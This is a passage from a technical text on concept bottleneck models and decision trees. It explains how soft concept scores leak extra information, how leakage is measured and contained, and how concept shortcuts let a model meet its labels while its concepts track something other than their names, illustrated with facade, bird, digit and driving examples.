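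| Style | Score above 0.1 | Score of 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Baroque | 20 | 5 |
| Renaissance | 5 | 20 |

If all the scores are well below 0.5, they all round to a correct "no", and concept accuracy is perfect. But a tree that splits on whether the pointed-arch score exceeds 0.1 labels 40 of the 50 facades correctly instead of 25. Each side of the split has a four-to-one mix of styles, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the leakage within this group is 0.28 bits. Accuracy on the whole collection rises from 75 to 90 percent, the same gain as from the solomonic column in the earlier example. This is higher than the two true concepts allow, so the tree must be using other information.

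The path to the new Baroque leaf reads "horseshoe arch: no; pointed arch: more than 10 percent". None of these facades has a pointed arch, though a reader would probably take the path to mean that a hint of one suggests the Baroque. The network may be responding to curved ornament that slightly resembles a pointed arch. The path is exact, because the threshold did decide the label, but someone looking for the arch in the photographs can't tell why one facade passed and another failed. Correcting the score to its true value of 0 would send all 50 facades to the Renaissance leaf.

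### Where the extra information comes from

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that were useless for the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer was always no. A second network used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even, and was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar test without 3s and 4s and got 67 percent with soft scores and 50.5 percent with rounded ones.

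Margeloiu and colleagues had already linked leakage to joint training, but here the concept predictor never saw an odd-or-even label. Leakage still occurred because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Digits that look a little like a 4 score higher than digits that look nothing like one, so the score preserves part of how the images are arranged. In Mahinpei and colleagues' data, the "4" score largely followed the direction in which the images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

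The amount of leakage also depends on whether the scores are bounded. In an artificial task with three concepts, the label could be predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy from the true concepts, 89.5 percent from scores limited to between 0 and 1, and 95.9 percent from unrestricted scores. A soft tree's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the label.

Even meaningless concepts can predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and treated each one as a concept. With 100 of these concepts, soft scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 78.3 percent for the true yes-or-no values. Only the gap between the two is leakage as defined above. The 78.3 percent accuracy is a separate problem, because a long enough list of hard concepts can identify images whatever the concepts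 are.

Joint training makes leakage worse because it rewards scores that help predict the label, as the calculation with $\lambda$ showed. In another artificial task, each example has three independent numbers, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model had concepts for only the first two. Their true values determine the label half the time, and otherwise "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a model using only those values can be at most 75 percent accurate. A jointly trained bottleneck with just these two scores was more than 90 percent accurate when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. Each score also predicted the missing third concept fairly well.

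### Measuring leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates leakage in any bottleneck model by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. The method calibrates both classifiers, since overconfident probabilities would distort the result, and then estimates leakage as the difference between their average log losses. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, XGBoost gave the most reliable estimates. Some estimates on small datasets were negative, although true leakage cannot be, so a small estimate in either direction is weak evidence about leakage.

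*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage with a simpler score. It adds concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the label, and at each step compares how well a linear classifier predicts the label from the learned concepts and from the true ones. The score is the average gap between the two.

Under this definition, leakage cannot exceed $H(y\mid c)$, so it is zero for a complete concept set, whatever the scores contain. CUB's 112 species-level attributes form such a set. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a joint soft model on them with $\lambda=0.01$. It identified the species in 82.1 percent of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 percent. One wrong concept is enough to fail that test, but the scores were clearly conveying the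 species in some way other than through correct concept predictions. The definition misses this because someone who already knows the true attributes learns nothing more about the species from the scores.

Two other measures avoid this by assessing one concept or one pair of concepts at a time. *Concept-task leakage* is the information that a predicted concept gives about the label, minus what the true concept would give. *Interconcept leakage* is the same difference for the information one concept gives about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four kinds of model, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and 0.012, respectively. A model called ECBM scored 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score is reassuring only if the model's label prediction depends on the concepts.

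### Locating leakage in a tree

These measures give one number for a whole model, but a tree can show which paths are affected. Simply comparing a tree fitted to true concepts with one fitted to soft scores doesn't work well, because a different threshold at the root can change everything below it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo, who wrote *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the tree fitted to true concepts and extend only its leaves:

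1. Train the concept predictor on the true concepts. Separately, fit a tree to the true concepts and labels, with a minimum number of training examples per leaf.
2. Calibrate the concept scores, so that the predictor is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident.
3. Take the training examples at one leaf. Replace the true values of the concepts on its path with the calibrated scores, and keep the true values of all other concepts.
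4. Fit a new tree to these examples with the same minimum leaf size. If it finds a useful split, attach it to the leaf. Otherwise, leave the leaf as it was.
5. Record the information gain of each soft split as its leakage.

All the examples at a leaf have the same true answers to the questions on its path, so those answers can't separate them further. If a threshold on one of the scores does separate them, that score must contain information beyond those answers. Keeping the minimum leaf size the same ensures that the new split isn't just the result of a looser stopping rule.

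The information gain is the drop in entropy that ordinary tree fitting uses to choose its questions. For the leaf with 50 Baroque and Renaissance facades, it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, the same as the leakage calculated from the definition.

The gain can be misleading if a builder computes it on the examples used to choose the threshold. The minimum leaf size for CUB was one photograph. If a leaf held two birds of different species, with scores of 0.61 and 0.62, a threshold between them would gain a full bit even if the difference were noise. Recomputing the gain on held-out images is safer.

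The result also depends on when the first tree stops splitting. Ragkousis and Parbhoo applied the method to intensive-care records, with concepts for the severity of failure in six organ systems. When each leaf needed at least 150 patients, the method found a soft split among patients with moderate kidney failure. They were more likely to survive if the predictor was over 80 percent confident that the failure was moderate. With a minimum of 70, the tree could split these patients by the true condition of their heart and circulation, and the soft split disappeared. With a minimum of 30, the method produced a strange rule in which patients were more likely to survive if the predictor was over 90 percent confident that their kidney failure was severe. The researchers take such rules as a sign of noisy concept labels.

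The woodpecker example mentioned earlier comes from this method. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of CUB's 112 attributes to imitate an incomplete concept set. The tree fitted to the true values sent red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers to the same leaf. The extension separates them with a 70 percent threshold on the score for "solid breast pattern". Red-bellied woodpeckers fall below it and most red-headed ones above. After looking at many photographs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that the red-headed woodpecker's plain white breast looks more clearly solid, while the red-bellied woodpecker's breast often shows orange dots.

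This reason is much better than the pointed arch in the facade example, since the score at least responds to the breast. But the path shows only the predictor's confidence, so the reader still has to guess that the dots matter. A concept such as "spotted breast" would show the difference between the two birds directly.

### How much accuracy leakage adds

The method works with sequential or joint concept scores. The table compares these mixed trees with a hard tree and with an ordinary tree fitted to soft scores throughout. Morpho-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose concepts are ranges of thickness, area, length, width, height and slant.

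| Model | Digits: label | Digits: concepts | CUB, 45 concepts: label | CUB, 45 concepts: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.2% | 89.9% | 46.5% | 94.8% |
| Mixed tree, sequential scores | 49.6% | 89.9% | 47.4% | 94.8% |
| Soft tree, sequential scores | 48.4% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
| Mixed tree, joint scores, $\lambda=0.1$ | 83.2% | 83.4% | 56.6% | 94.2% |
| Mixed tree, joint scores, $\lambda=100$ | 50.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% | 95.0% |
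| Ordinary network | 100.0% | – | 84.4% | – |

On the digits, joint training with $\lambda=0.1$ raised label accuracy by 36 points over the hard tree and lowered concept accuracy by 6.5 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 removed nearly all of the gain. On CUB, the tree with joint scores was almost ten points more accurate than the hard tree even at $\lambda=100$, where its concepts were also slightly more accurate. Good concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. This tree also did much better than the mixed tree with sequential scores, which is puzzling because joint training with such a large $\lambda$ should be close to sequential training. Calibration probably doesn't explain the difference, since the method used for CUB normally keeps scores in the same order and a tree can move its thresholds to match.

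The joint results are only indirect evidence about training through a tree, because Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained the joint concept predictor with a linear layer as the label part and fitted the tree to its scores afterwards. Training through the linear layer adjusted the scores of all the concepts at once, through weighted sums, whereas training through a fixed tree would adjust the scores of the concepts along the path to the correct leaf. This experiment doesn't show whether the leakage would then be larger or smaller.

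In a smaller version of the digit task, with only 6s, 8s and 9s, leakage was spread unevenly across the hard tree's fifteen paths. Sequential scores extended three paths, and the largest gain was 0.23 bits, which raised accuracy on that path from 45 to 58 percent. Joint scores extended six paths, and on the same path the gain was 0.97 bits and accuracy rose to 81 percent. A yes-or-no question can supply at most one bit, so this one was almost as informative as possible, even though the examples on the path already shared the same true answer for the concept it tests.

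### Fidelity does not reveal leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also compared trees with Entropy-Net, a neural label predictor that produces a logic formula for each class. Both received sequentially trained soft scores:

| Dataset | Tree: label accuracy | Tree: fidelity | Entropy-Net: label accuracy | Accuracy of its formulas | Fidelity of its formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 48.4% | 100% | 52.3% | 25.0% | 77.8% |
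| CUB, 45 concepts | 55.6% | 100% | 65.2% | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Intensive care | 83.1% | 100% | 83.3% | 68.9% | 56.1% |

Entropy-Net was more accurate, but its formulas often did not match its predictions. When concepts are missing, a formula can lack the condition that would exclude a similar class, so the same image can satisfy the formulas for several classes. A tree's fidelity is always 100 percent because its path is the rule that produces the label.

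However, the soft tree also has perfect fidelity, even though any of its thresholds may rely on leakage. Fidelity compares the path with the model's label, so it can't detect when a threshold uses something other than its named concept.

### Removing or containing it

The simplest remedy is to round the scores before they reach the tree. On CUB with 45 concepts, a tree that uses rounded scores (a hard tree) is nine points less accurate than one that uses soft scores. Fitting the tree to true concepts (independent training) has the same effect as rounding, even if the tree later receives soft scores, because true values are all 0 or 1 and the natural threshold between them is 0.5. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's hard and independently trained trees had identical accuracies on all three datasets.

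Rounding concept scores can't remove information carried by wrong predictions. If a network predicts a solomonic column whenever a building has a broken pediment, even when the column is absent, that prediction still reveals the style, even as a hard yes-or-no concept.

Havasi and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy without soft scores. Their concept predictor is *autoregressive*: it predicts the concepts in order, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. With all 112 CUB attributes, this raised a hard model's label accuracy from 79.5 to 81.7 percent and the share of photographs with every concept correct from 68.0 to 81.4 percent. Training took roughly 4.6 hours instead of 2.1, based on their figures for time per pass and number of passes.

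The two final percentages are close enough to suggest that the network may be inferring the attributes from the species, as described earlier. The method also needs to change for a tree. Havasi and colleagues average the label over 200 random draws of the yes-or-no concepts, but a tree would send different draws down different paths, and the average would be a mixture much like soft routing. To show one exact path, the builder has to choose one set of concept values.

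Confining leakage to marked leaves keeps most of the tree free of it and shows readers where it can occur, but the accuracy gains can be small. With sequential scores, the extended leaves added 2.4 points on the digits and 0.9 on CUB, where a tree that could use soft thresholds everywhere gained nine. Smaller leaves improve accuracy but make the tree much harder to inspect. Lowering the minimum leaf size from 150 digits to 5 raised accuracy from 49.6 to 55.2 percent but increased the number of nodes from 147 to 2,455.

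Marked leaves are perhaps most useful as a guide to adding concepts, since each one shows which classes the current concepts can't separate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that total leakage on CUB fell as they added groups of attributes. But somebody has to label the new concepts, and some visible differences have no convenient name. A new concept may also be hidden in many photographs. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a bird's belly colour, which helps identify the species if a person supplies it but can't be read from a photograph that doesn't show the belly.

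The last option is a *residual channel*, an extra set of unnamed values that carries whatever the concepts miss. In Mahinpei and colleagues' task with three numbers, adding one unnamed soft score didn't work. It failed to settle on the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked. Havasi and colleagues had more success with hard concepts and a channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. On incomplete concept sets, their model matched the accuracy of a joint soft model, and users could switch the channel off to get a prediction from the named concepts alone. Comparing the two predictions gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

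$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

$C$ is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. In the facade example with two kinds of arch, the concepts supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the style, so $C$ is 0.75 if the photograph fully determines the style.

### The case for keeping it

Early work mostly tried to prevent leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept sets are usually incomplete and people won't use an inaccurate model. The paper calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting a concept.

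His main example is a CUB model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. Its training included an extra loss, computed with the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, which rewards the label part for using them. The model identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the unnamed values. The two models' concept scores were about equally good. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the model without leakage, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of that model. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

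This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named concepts sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the labels, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed values can together have a large effect. The 22 concepts don't account for the gain of almost 26 points, which is about a third of the model's correct labels.

A hard tree's path fully determines its prediction, however few concepts the tree has, though with fewer concepts the prediction will be wrong more often. Hard trees are therefore an exception to Espinosa Zarlenga's further argument that, when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. In a tree with a residual channel, the path no longer fully determines the prediction wherever the tree uses the unnamed values. If it uses them only at certain leaves, it is much like Schwartz and colleagues' tree, which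 defers to another network at its weaker leaves.

### When doubt is real information

A soft score can also be useful because the concept itself is uncertain. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the examples of one class were always ambiguous, so that no classifier could tell whether they had the concept. An uncertain score was therefore good evidence for that class. Rounding the scores removed this evidence and left label accuracy at 52 percent, near chance.

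To solve this, they ran the concept predictor many times with a random part of the network switched off, rounded each answer, and used the share of "yes" votes as the score. This raised accuracy to 95 percent. On another dataset, where the concept was clear but irrelevant to the label, vote shares gave 50 percent accuracy, as they should, while ordinary soft scores leaked enough to reach 86 percent. Averaging the soft scores over the runs without rounding still gave 84 percent. The method captured less when the ambiguity was slight, reaching 60 percent while soft scores reached nearly 100. The tests used only artificial points and handwritten digits, and a vote share is still a number between 0 and 1, so it may leak on photographs.

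The formula for leakage doesn't distinguish real doubt from other extra information. In the dataset with ambiguous examples, the vote shares predict the label and the true concepts don't, so the formula counts everything the vote shares contribute as leakage. Calibration doesn't distinguish the two either. Suppose Baroque facades look more like Gothic ones than Renaissance facades do. A perfectly calibrated predictor could give the Baroque facades higher pointed-arch scores, because more of the facades that look like them have pointed arches. The scores would be correct as probabilities and would still separate two styles that have no pointed arches.

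Human disagreement, where available, is a better standard. For galaxies, a builder could replace the yes-or-no concepts in the formula with the volunteers' vote shares from Galaxy Zoo. Shared human uncertainty would then count as part of the concept, and only the additional information in the scores would count as leakage. This isn't possible with CUB, because only one worker annotated each photograph.

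## Concepts that fit the tree but mean something else

Rounding removes the extra information in soft scores, but a concept may still not match its name. Even when every score is a yes or no and the tree gets every label right, "pointed arch" can respond to something other than pointed arches. A *concept shortcut* is a learned concept that gives correct labels through the tree but tracks something other than what its name describes. Most of the theory comes from neuro-symbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks with logical rules, where researchers use the term *reasoning shortcut*.

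### Counting the alternatives

The simplest case is a fixed tree whose concept predictor learns from labels alone. Take the first two questions of the monument tree and label every remaining facade "other". The two concepts have four possible combinations of true values. Suppose the predictor recodes them, so that it always reports a given true combination as some fixed combination, which may be a different one. The label stays right as long as the reported combination leads to the same leaf label as the true one:

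| Horseshoe arch | Pointed arch | Label | Combinations with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Hispanic-Muslim | 2 |
| yes | no | Hispanic-Muslim | 2 |
| no | yes | Gothic | 1 |
| no | no | Other | 1 |

The last column gives the number of choices for each row, so 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 recodings leave every label unchanged. In general, if $N_y$ combinations lead to label $y$, the number is

$$\prod_y N_y^{N_y}$$

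One of these recodings is the correct one. The product is a special case of a counting theorem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). It holds when the image determines its true concepts, the concepts determine the label, every combination of concepts occurs in training, and the network is flexible enough to learn any recoding.

All four recodings in this example leave every decision path unchanged. They differ only in the predictor's output for pointed arches on facades that have a horseshoe arch, and the tree never tests those facades for a pointed arch.

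The *exclusive-or* of two concepts, by contrast, has the label "yes" when exactly one of them is present. A tree for it must test both concepts on every path, so each combination has its own leaf, and two leaves share each label. There are $2^2\times2^2=16$ ways to recode the concepts that preserve the labels, but only the one that leaves both concepts unchanged sends every input down the correct path. Another reverses both concepts, so the tree gets every label right even though every concept value is wrong.

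Marconato and colleagues' main example is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. As a tree, the rule tests for a pedestrian first, then for a red light, and outputs "go" if it finds neither. The layout is the same as in the arch example, except that two leaves share the label "stop". Three of the four combinations lead to "stop", so the count is $3^3\times1=27$. The model can classify every pedestrian as a red light and still stop whenever it should. But if someone later reuses its concepts in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during an emergency.

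| Tree | Recodings that keep every label | Recodings that also keep every path |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of arch, three labels | 4 | 4 |
| Monument tree, three questions | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pedestrian or red light, two labels | 27 | 4 |
| Exclusive-or, two labels | 16 | 1 |

The last column is the same product taken over leaves instead of labels. The two columns agree exactly when each label has a single leaf, because then only one path leads to the right label. A designer can therefore prevent this kind of shortcut by splitting a label. If the training data distinguishes "stop for a pedestrian" from "stop for a light", the count for the driving tree falls from 27 to 4. The problem occurs in any tree with several leaves per class. If a bird species has one leaf for males with a red throat and another for females without one, training on species alone does not penalize the model for sending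 either sex to the wrong leaf.

Combinations missing from the training data also loosen the constraints. If no training facade has both kinds of arch, the predictor can output anything for such a facade, including values that lead to the wrong label.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that for logical rules in general, deciding whether a rule is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also show that a rule can fail to determine the concepts even when swapping two concept values never turns one valid assignment into another, so a quick check for such swaps is not enough. A fixed tree is easier to analyze if every combination of concept values can occur. With $k$ concepts, a leaf reached after $d$ different questions receives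 $2^{k-d}$ combinations, so the builder can compute both columns of the table from the layout alone.

For harder cases, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called countrss, which turns the count into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The program assumes that the predictor handles each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. It is part of rsbench, a 2024 suite of benchmark tasks whose true concepts fully determine the labels.

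### Recognising the class instead of the concept

The monument tree's concept predictors can rely on the wrong evidence even though the tree has one leaf per style. If a Gothic facade gets the right label, its path must read "horseshoe arch: no; pointed arch: yes". But the theorem compares only the values that predictors report, and two predictors can report the same values from different evidence. One network might detect pointed arches, while another might recognise Gothic buildings by their tall proportions and dark stone and report "pointed arch: yes" for all of them. On photographs where the tree's rule holds, both networks give the same, correct answers. They differ on a Gothic facade whose pointed arches are gone, or on a pale, low building with a pointed arch.

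The theorem also assumes that the rule is right for every image, but many Baroque facades have no solomonic column. With one leaf per class, every Baroque facade needs the same answers on the path to be classified correctly, so the facades without the column must be given wrong answers.

As the training section showed, the label loss in such a tree has the same effect as extra concept annotations copied from the path to the correct leaf. The labels that Koh and colleagues made for CUB by majority vote have a very similar effect, because every image of a species gets the same concept labels. The concept loss is supposed to tie each score to its name, but with these labels it also rewards recognizing the species.

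An imaginary species has 60 photographs, 40 of red-throated males and 20 of females without the red throat. The majority label for all 60 is "red throat: yes". A predictor that detects red throats outputs "no" for the females, so its measured accuracy on this species is 67 percent. A predictor that recognises the species and ignores the throat gets 100 percent. With labels for individual photographs, the throat detector would get 100 percent and the species recogniser 67 percent. On the real data, the majority labels agree with the workers' labels for individual photographs on about 82 percent of image–attribute pairs, so a perfect species recogniser would have a concept accuracy of 100 percent by the majority labels and about 82 percent by the workers' labels.

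A model can therefore have good concept accuracy on CUB without detecting any attributes, so this accuracy alone does not show whether a particular model detects them.

### How often training finds a shortcut

Even when shortcuts exist, a network could happen to learn the true concepts, but experiments by Marconato and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is rare when nothing favours them. They gave a model three true bits as input and trained it to predict whether the number of ones was odd, using only that label. The model produced its own version of the three bits, and a fixed rule computed the prediction from those. They repeated this with three neuro-symbolic methods until each had produced 30 nearly optimal models, and all 90 models had learned a shortcut. Copying the input would have solved the task, but the product formula gives 65,535 other solutions.

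The next experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with their sum as the label. Between 83 and 100 percent of the models learned a shortcut, depending on the method. More data would not have helped, since the training set already contained every possible pair.

DeepProbLog, one of the three methods, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it, treating the concepts as independent given the image. A fixed tree with soft routing gives the same result as long as no path tests a concept twice, so soft routing alone does not prevent concepts from taking on unintended meanings. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) makes the general point that softening a logical rule usually preserves its optimal solutions, including the unintended ones.

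Readers also can't tell from the scores that the model could have chosen another recoding. Suppose that in the exclusive-or task, "yes, no" and "no, yes" fit the labels equally well for some image. To express this uncertainty, the model should give each combination a probability of one half. But a soft tree has only one score per concept, and setting both scores to 0.5 gives all four combinations a probability of one quarter, including "yes, yes" and "no, no", which lead to the wrong label. Training therefore pushes the scores close to 0 or 1 to match one of the two combinations, whether or not it is the true one.

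Processing the parts of the input separately removed the shortcuts from both experiments. With one digit per pass, the network can't swap the two digits or adjust one to compensate for the other. But this depends on the rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, tested DeepProbLog with a correct fixed rule and separate processing on three tasks. They measured the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of true positives that the model finds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were:

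| Task | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 99 | 43 |
| Three classes of scenes with simple 3D objects | 99 | 25 |

Sum labels are enough to identify the digits once the model has to process each digit separately, but labels for whether the sum is odd are not, because a model can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get the parity right. Label accuracy is nearly the same in all three rows.

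Separate processing is also hard to apply to the concepts in this reference. Digits occupy different parts of an image, but the shape and margin of a lesion occupy the same part. For facades, the model's builder would first need a reliable way to find each arch and column.

Learning the tree as well as the concepts makes the ambiguity worse. For exclusive-or, 168 combinations of a recoding and a rule give the right labels. Eight of these are harmless, because they only reorder the concepts or swap yes and no, and the rule undoes the change. That leaves 160 shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule is fixed. For the odd-sum task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts under a fixed rule and about 100,000 under a learned one.

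They also tested a bottleneck model with a learned label part on new combinations. The training pairs were even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, and the test pairs were even–odd. A model can fit the training data by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first, which gives −1 for the new pairs. The label score was 99 on familiar combinations and 1 on new ones. Training on all the true concepts raised the score on new combinations only to 40, but it rose to 97 when the label part also learned the correct rule from true concept values. This supports fixing the tree when an expert knows the rule, because a model trained with concept labels alone can still learn a different one.

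### How much concept supervision removes

In theory, labeling every concept in every combination eliminates shortcuts completely, but fewer labels can be enough. In the exclusive-or tree, fully annotating one of the four combinations halves the number of recodings from 16 to 8, and each further combination halves it again. But if annotators label only the first concept, on images of all four combinations, the number falls to 1, because the first concept and the class label together determine the second concept.

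In the driving tree, annotating pedestrians in all combinations likewise reduces the 27 recodings to the four that keep every path, and nobody has to annotate red lights. With a limited budget, annotators should therefore start with the questions that separate leaves with the same label. This reasoning covers only the values on the path, so a predictor can still get the right value from the wrong part of the image.

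The gains in practice are large but incomplete. Marconato and colleagues' 2023 study includes BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The $F_1$ scores for DeepProbLog were:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Labels and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
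| Labels and concepts, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts only, then the fixed rule | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. Evidently, much of the model's original accuracy on actions did not depend on correct concepts. The last row helps explain why the concept score stopped near 60. The predictor in that row was never trained on the action labels, so its errors cannot come from shortcuts learned from those labels. Some come from the annotations, because many scenes labelled "turn left" have the concepts needed for that action marked as absent.

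Concept supervision helped less when the training set omitted many combinations. In another of their digit tasks, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Although all the models processed the digits separately, DeepProbLog had a label score of 85 and a concept score of 0.1, because even and odd digits could exchange meanings without changing the sums. Adding some concept supervision left the concept score at 0.1, but combining it with the penalty raised the score to 88. Logic Tensor Networks, which Rodríguez and colleagues used to add rules to their tree, went from 0.2 with concept supervision alone to 98.6 with both. A third method reached only 41.5 with both, so the combination isn't reliable.

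A second label can partly replace concept annotations. Models trained to predict both the sum and the product of two digits had concept scores between 98 and 100, while those trained on the sum alone scored about zero. The same applies to trees. If the two concepts in the exclusive-or tree also feed a second tree that tests whether both are present, only (0,1) and (1,0) still share both labels, and the number of concept mappings that fit the labels drops from 16 to 4. The difficulty is finding a second label that people already record and that depends on the same concepts.

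Another option is to label a few typical examples of each concept. According to the 2025 review by Marconato and colleagues, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) represents each concept by the average position of its labelled examples in the network's internal space and scores a new image by its distance from that average. If each concept's images form a separate cluster, even one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full supervision. According to the review, both this method and full supervision prevented all shortcuts in the simpler benchmarks but not on BDD-OIA, which uses real street scenes.

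The review also describes a way to choose what to annotate. The method trains a small group of concept predictors, usually five to ten, to predict the labels accurately while encouraging them to use different concept values. The labels don't determine the concepts on which the predictors disagree, so annotators can start with those. Agreement is less informative, because in a tree with one leaf per class, all accurate predictors must agree about every answer on the path, even if each recognises the class by different evidence.

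### When one concept stands in for another

Shortcuts can also arise when nobody trains on the class labels and every concept annotation is true. In the earlier example of 100 imaginary facades, 15 of the 25 Baroque facades have a solomonic column, and no other facade does. Suppose that 15 Baroque facades and no others have a broken pediment, and that the two elements occur independently within the Baroque group. A random facade then has a column with probability 0.15. A facade with a broken pediment must be Baroque, so its probability of having a column is 15/25, or 0.6.

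Suppose a photograph is cropped so that it shows the broken pediment but not the place where a column would stand. The best possible column score for this photograph is 0.6, which rounds to "yes". The concept loss rewards this answer because it is right more often than not. The predictor has learned how the elements occur together.

The effect can be strong enough to make the predictor ignore the column even when it is visible. Suppose half of the facades reaching the third question have a column. Columns are often in shadow, so their part of the image gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. Pediments are always clear, and they appear on 90 percent of facades with a column and 10 percent of those without. Suppose also that the two kinds of evidence are independent given whether there is a column.

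A clear view of a broken pediment multiplies the odds of a solomonic column by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Evidence from the column's own part of the image changes the odds by a factor of only 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the pediment evidence outweighs it when the two conflict. The rounded answer that minimises concept errors is therefore "yes" for every facade with a broken pediment and "no" for every other facade. This answer is right 90 percent of the time, but the concept labelled "solomonic column" is actually detecting broken pediments.

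What happens when this predictor meets buildings from another region, where the two elements go together less often? Its accuracy depends entirely on the pediments:

| Where the photographs come from | Pediment, if there is a column | Pediment, if there is no column | Accuracy of the trained predictor | Accuracy using only the column's part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
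| Weaker link | 70% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| No link | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the third answer is no more accurate than a coin toss. A Renaissance facade with a broken pediment added by a later owner follows the path no, no, yes, and the tree labels it Baroque. A Baroque facade with a column but no pediment ends at the Renaissance leaf. The path still determines the label exactly, so its fidelity is still 100 percent.

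This also affects how much support a path gives to a label. If another node on the same path tested for a broken pediment, the two answers would seem to confirm each other, but they would be a single observation because both would come from the pediment.

The concept predictor causes this problem, and holding the tree fixed does not prevent it. If the part of the model that predicts labels from concepts is also learned, it can make a similar substitution. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, this part can use either one, whatever the true rule is, even if every concept prediction is correct. A fixed tree at least prevents this second substitution.

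The most direct remedy is to collect photographs in which the two elements occur separately, or to give such photographs more weight in training. Restricting the predictor to the relevant part of the image also works, but it lowers accuracy in the training region from 90 to 80 percent. A developer who selects models by concept accuracy on photographs from that region will therefore choose the pediment detector.

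### Which parts of the image matter

Ideally, a score for "leg colour" depends only on the legs in the picture. Researchers call this property *locality*, as in the title of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They can examine it with *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for bottleneck models trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", the important pixels were spread over the whole bird, not just the wing. For "leg colour", no saliency method they used highlighted the leg. They found no concept that corresponded to a meaningful part of the image. Independently trained models gave the same result for both concepts, so joint training was not the cause.

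*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results with another method, which traces a score backwards through the network's layers. The bird's eye often received high relevance for concepts that had nothing to do with eyes. The models could also predict features of a body part, such as whether the bill was shorter than the head, without needing the part to be visible.

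These results are what one would expect if the models recognise species and infer the attributes, but a network that used correlations between body parts could produce the same maps. Saliency maps are also only estimates, and an unhighlighted leg may still have some influence. Covering the leg and checking whether the score changes would be a stronger test, and an audit of the finished tree should include tests like this.

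The usual CUB labels give every photograph of a species the same leg colour, even when a branch hides the legs. When the legs are hidden, the predictor can lower its loss only by using other parts of the image, so there is little reason to expect its leg colour concept to depend on the legs alone. Better training on the same labels would make the predictor better at using those other parts.

### When relying on a correlation is reasonable

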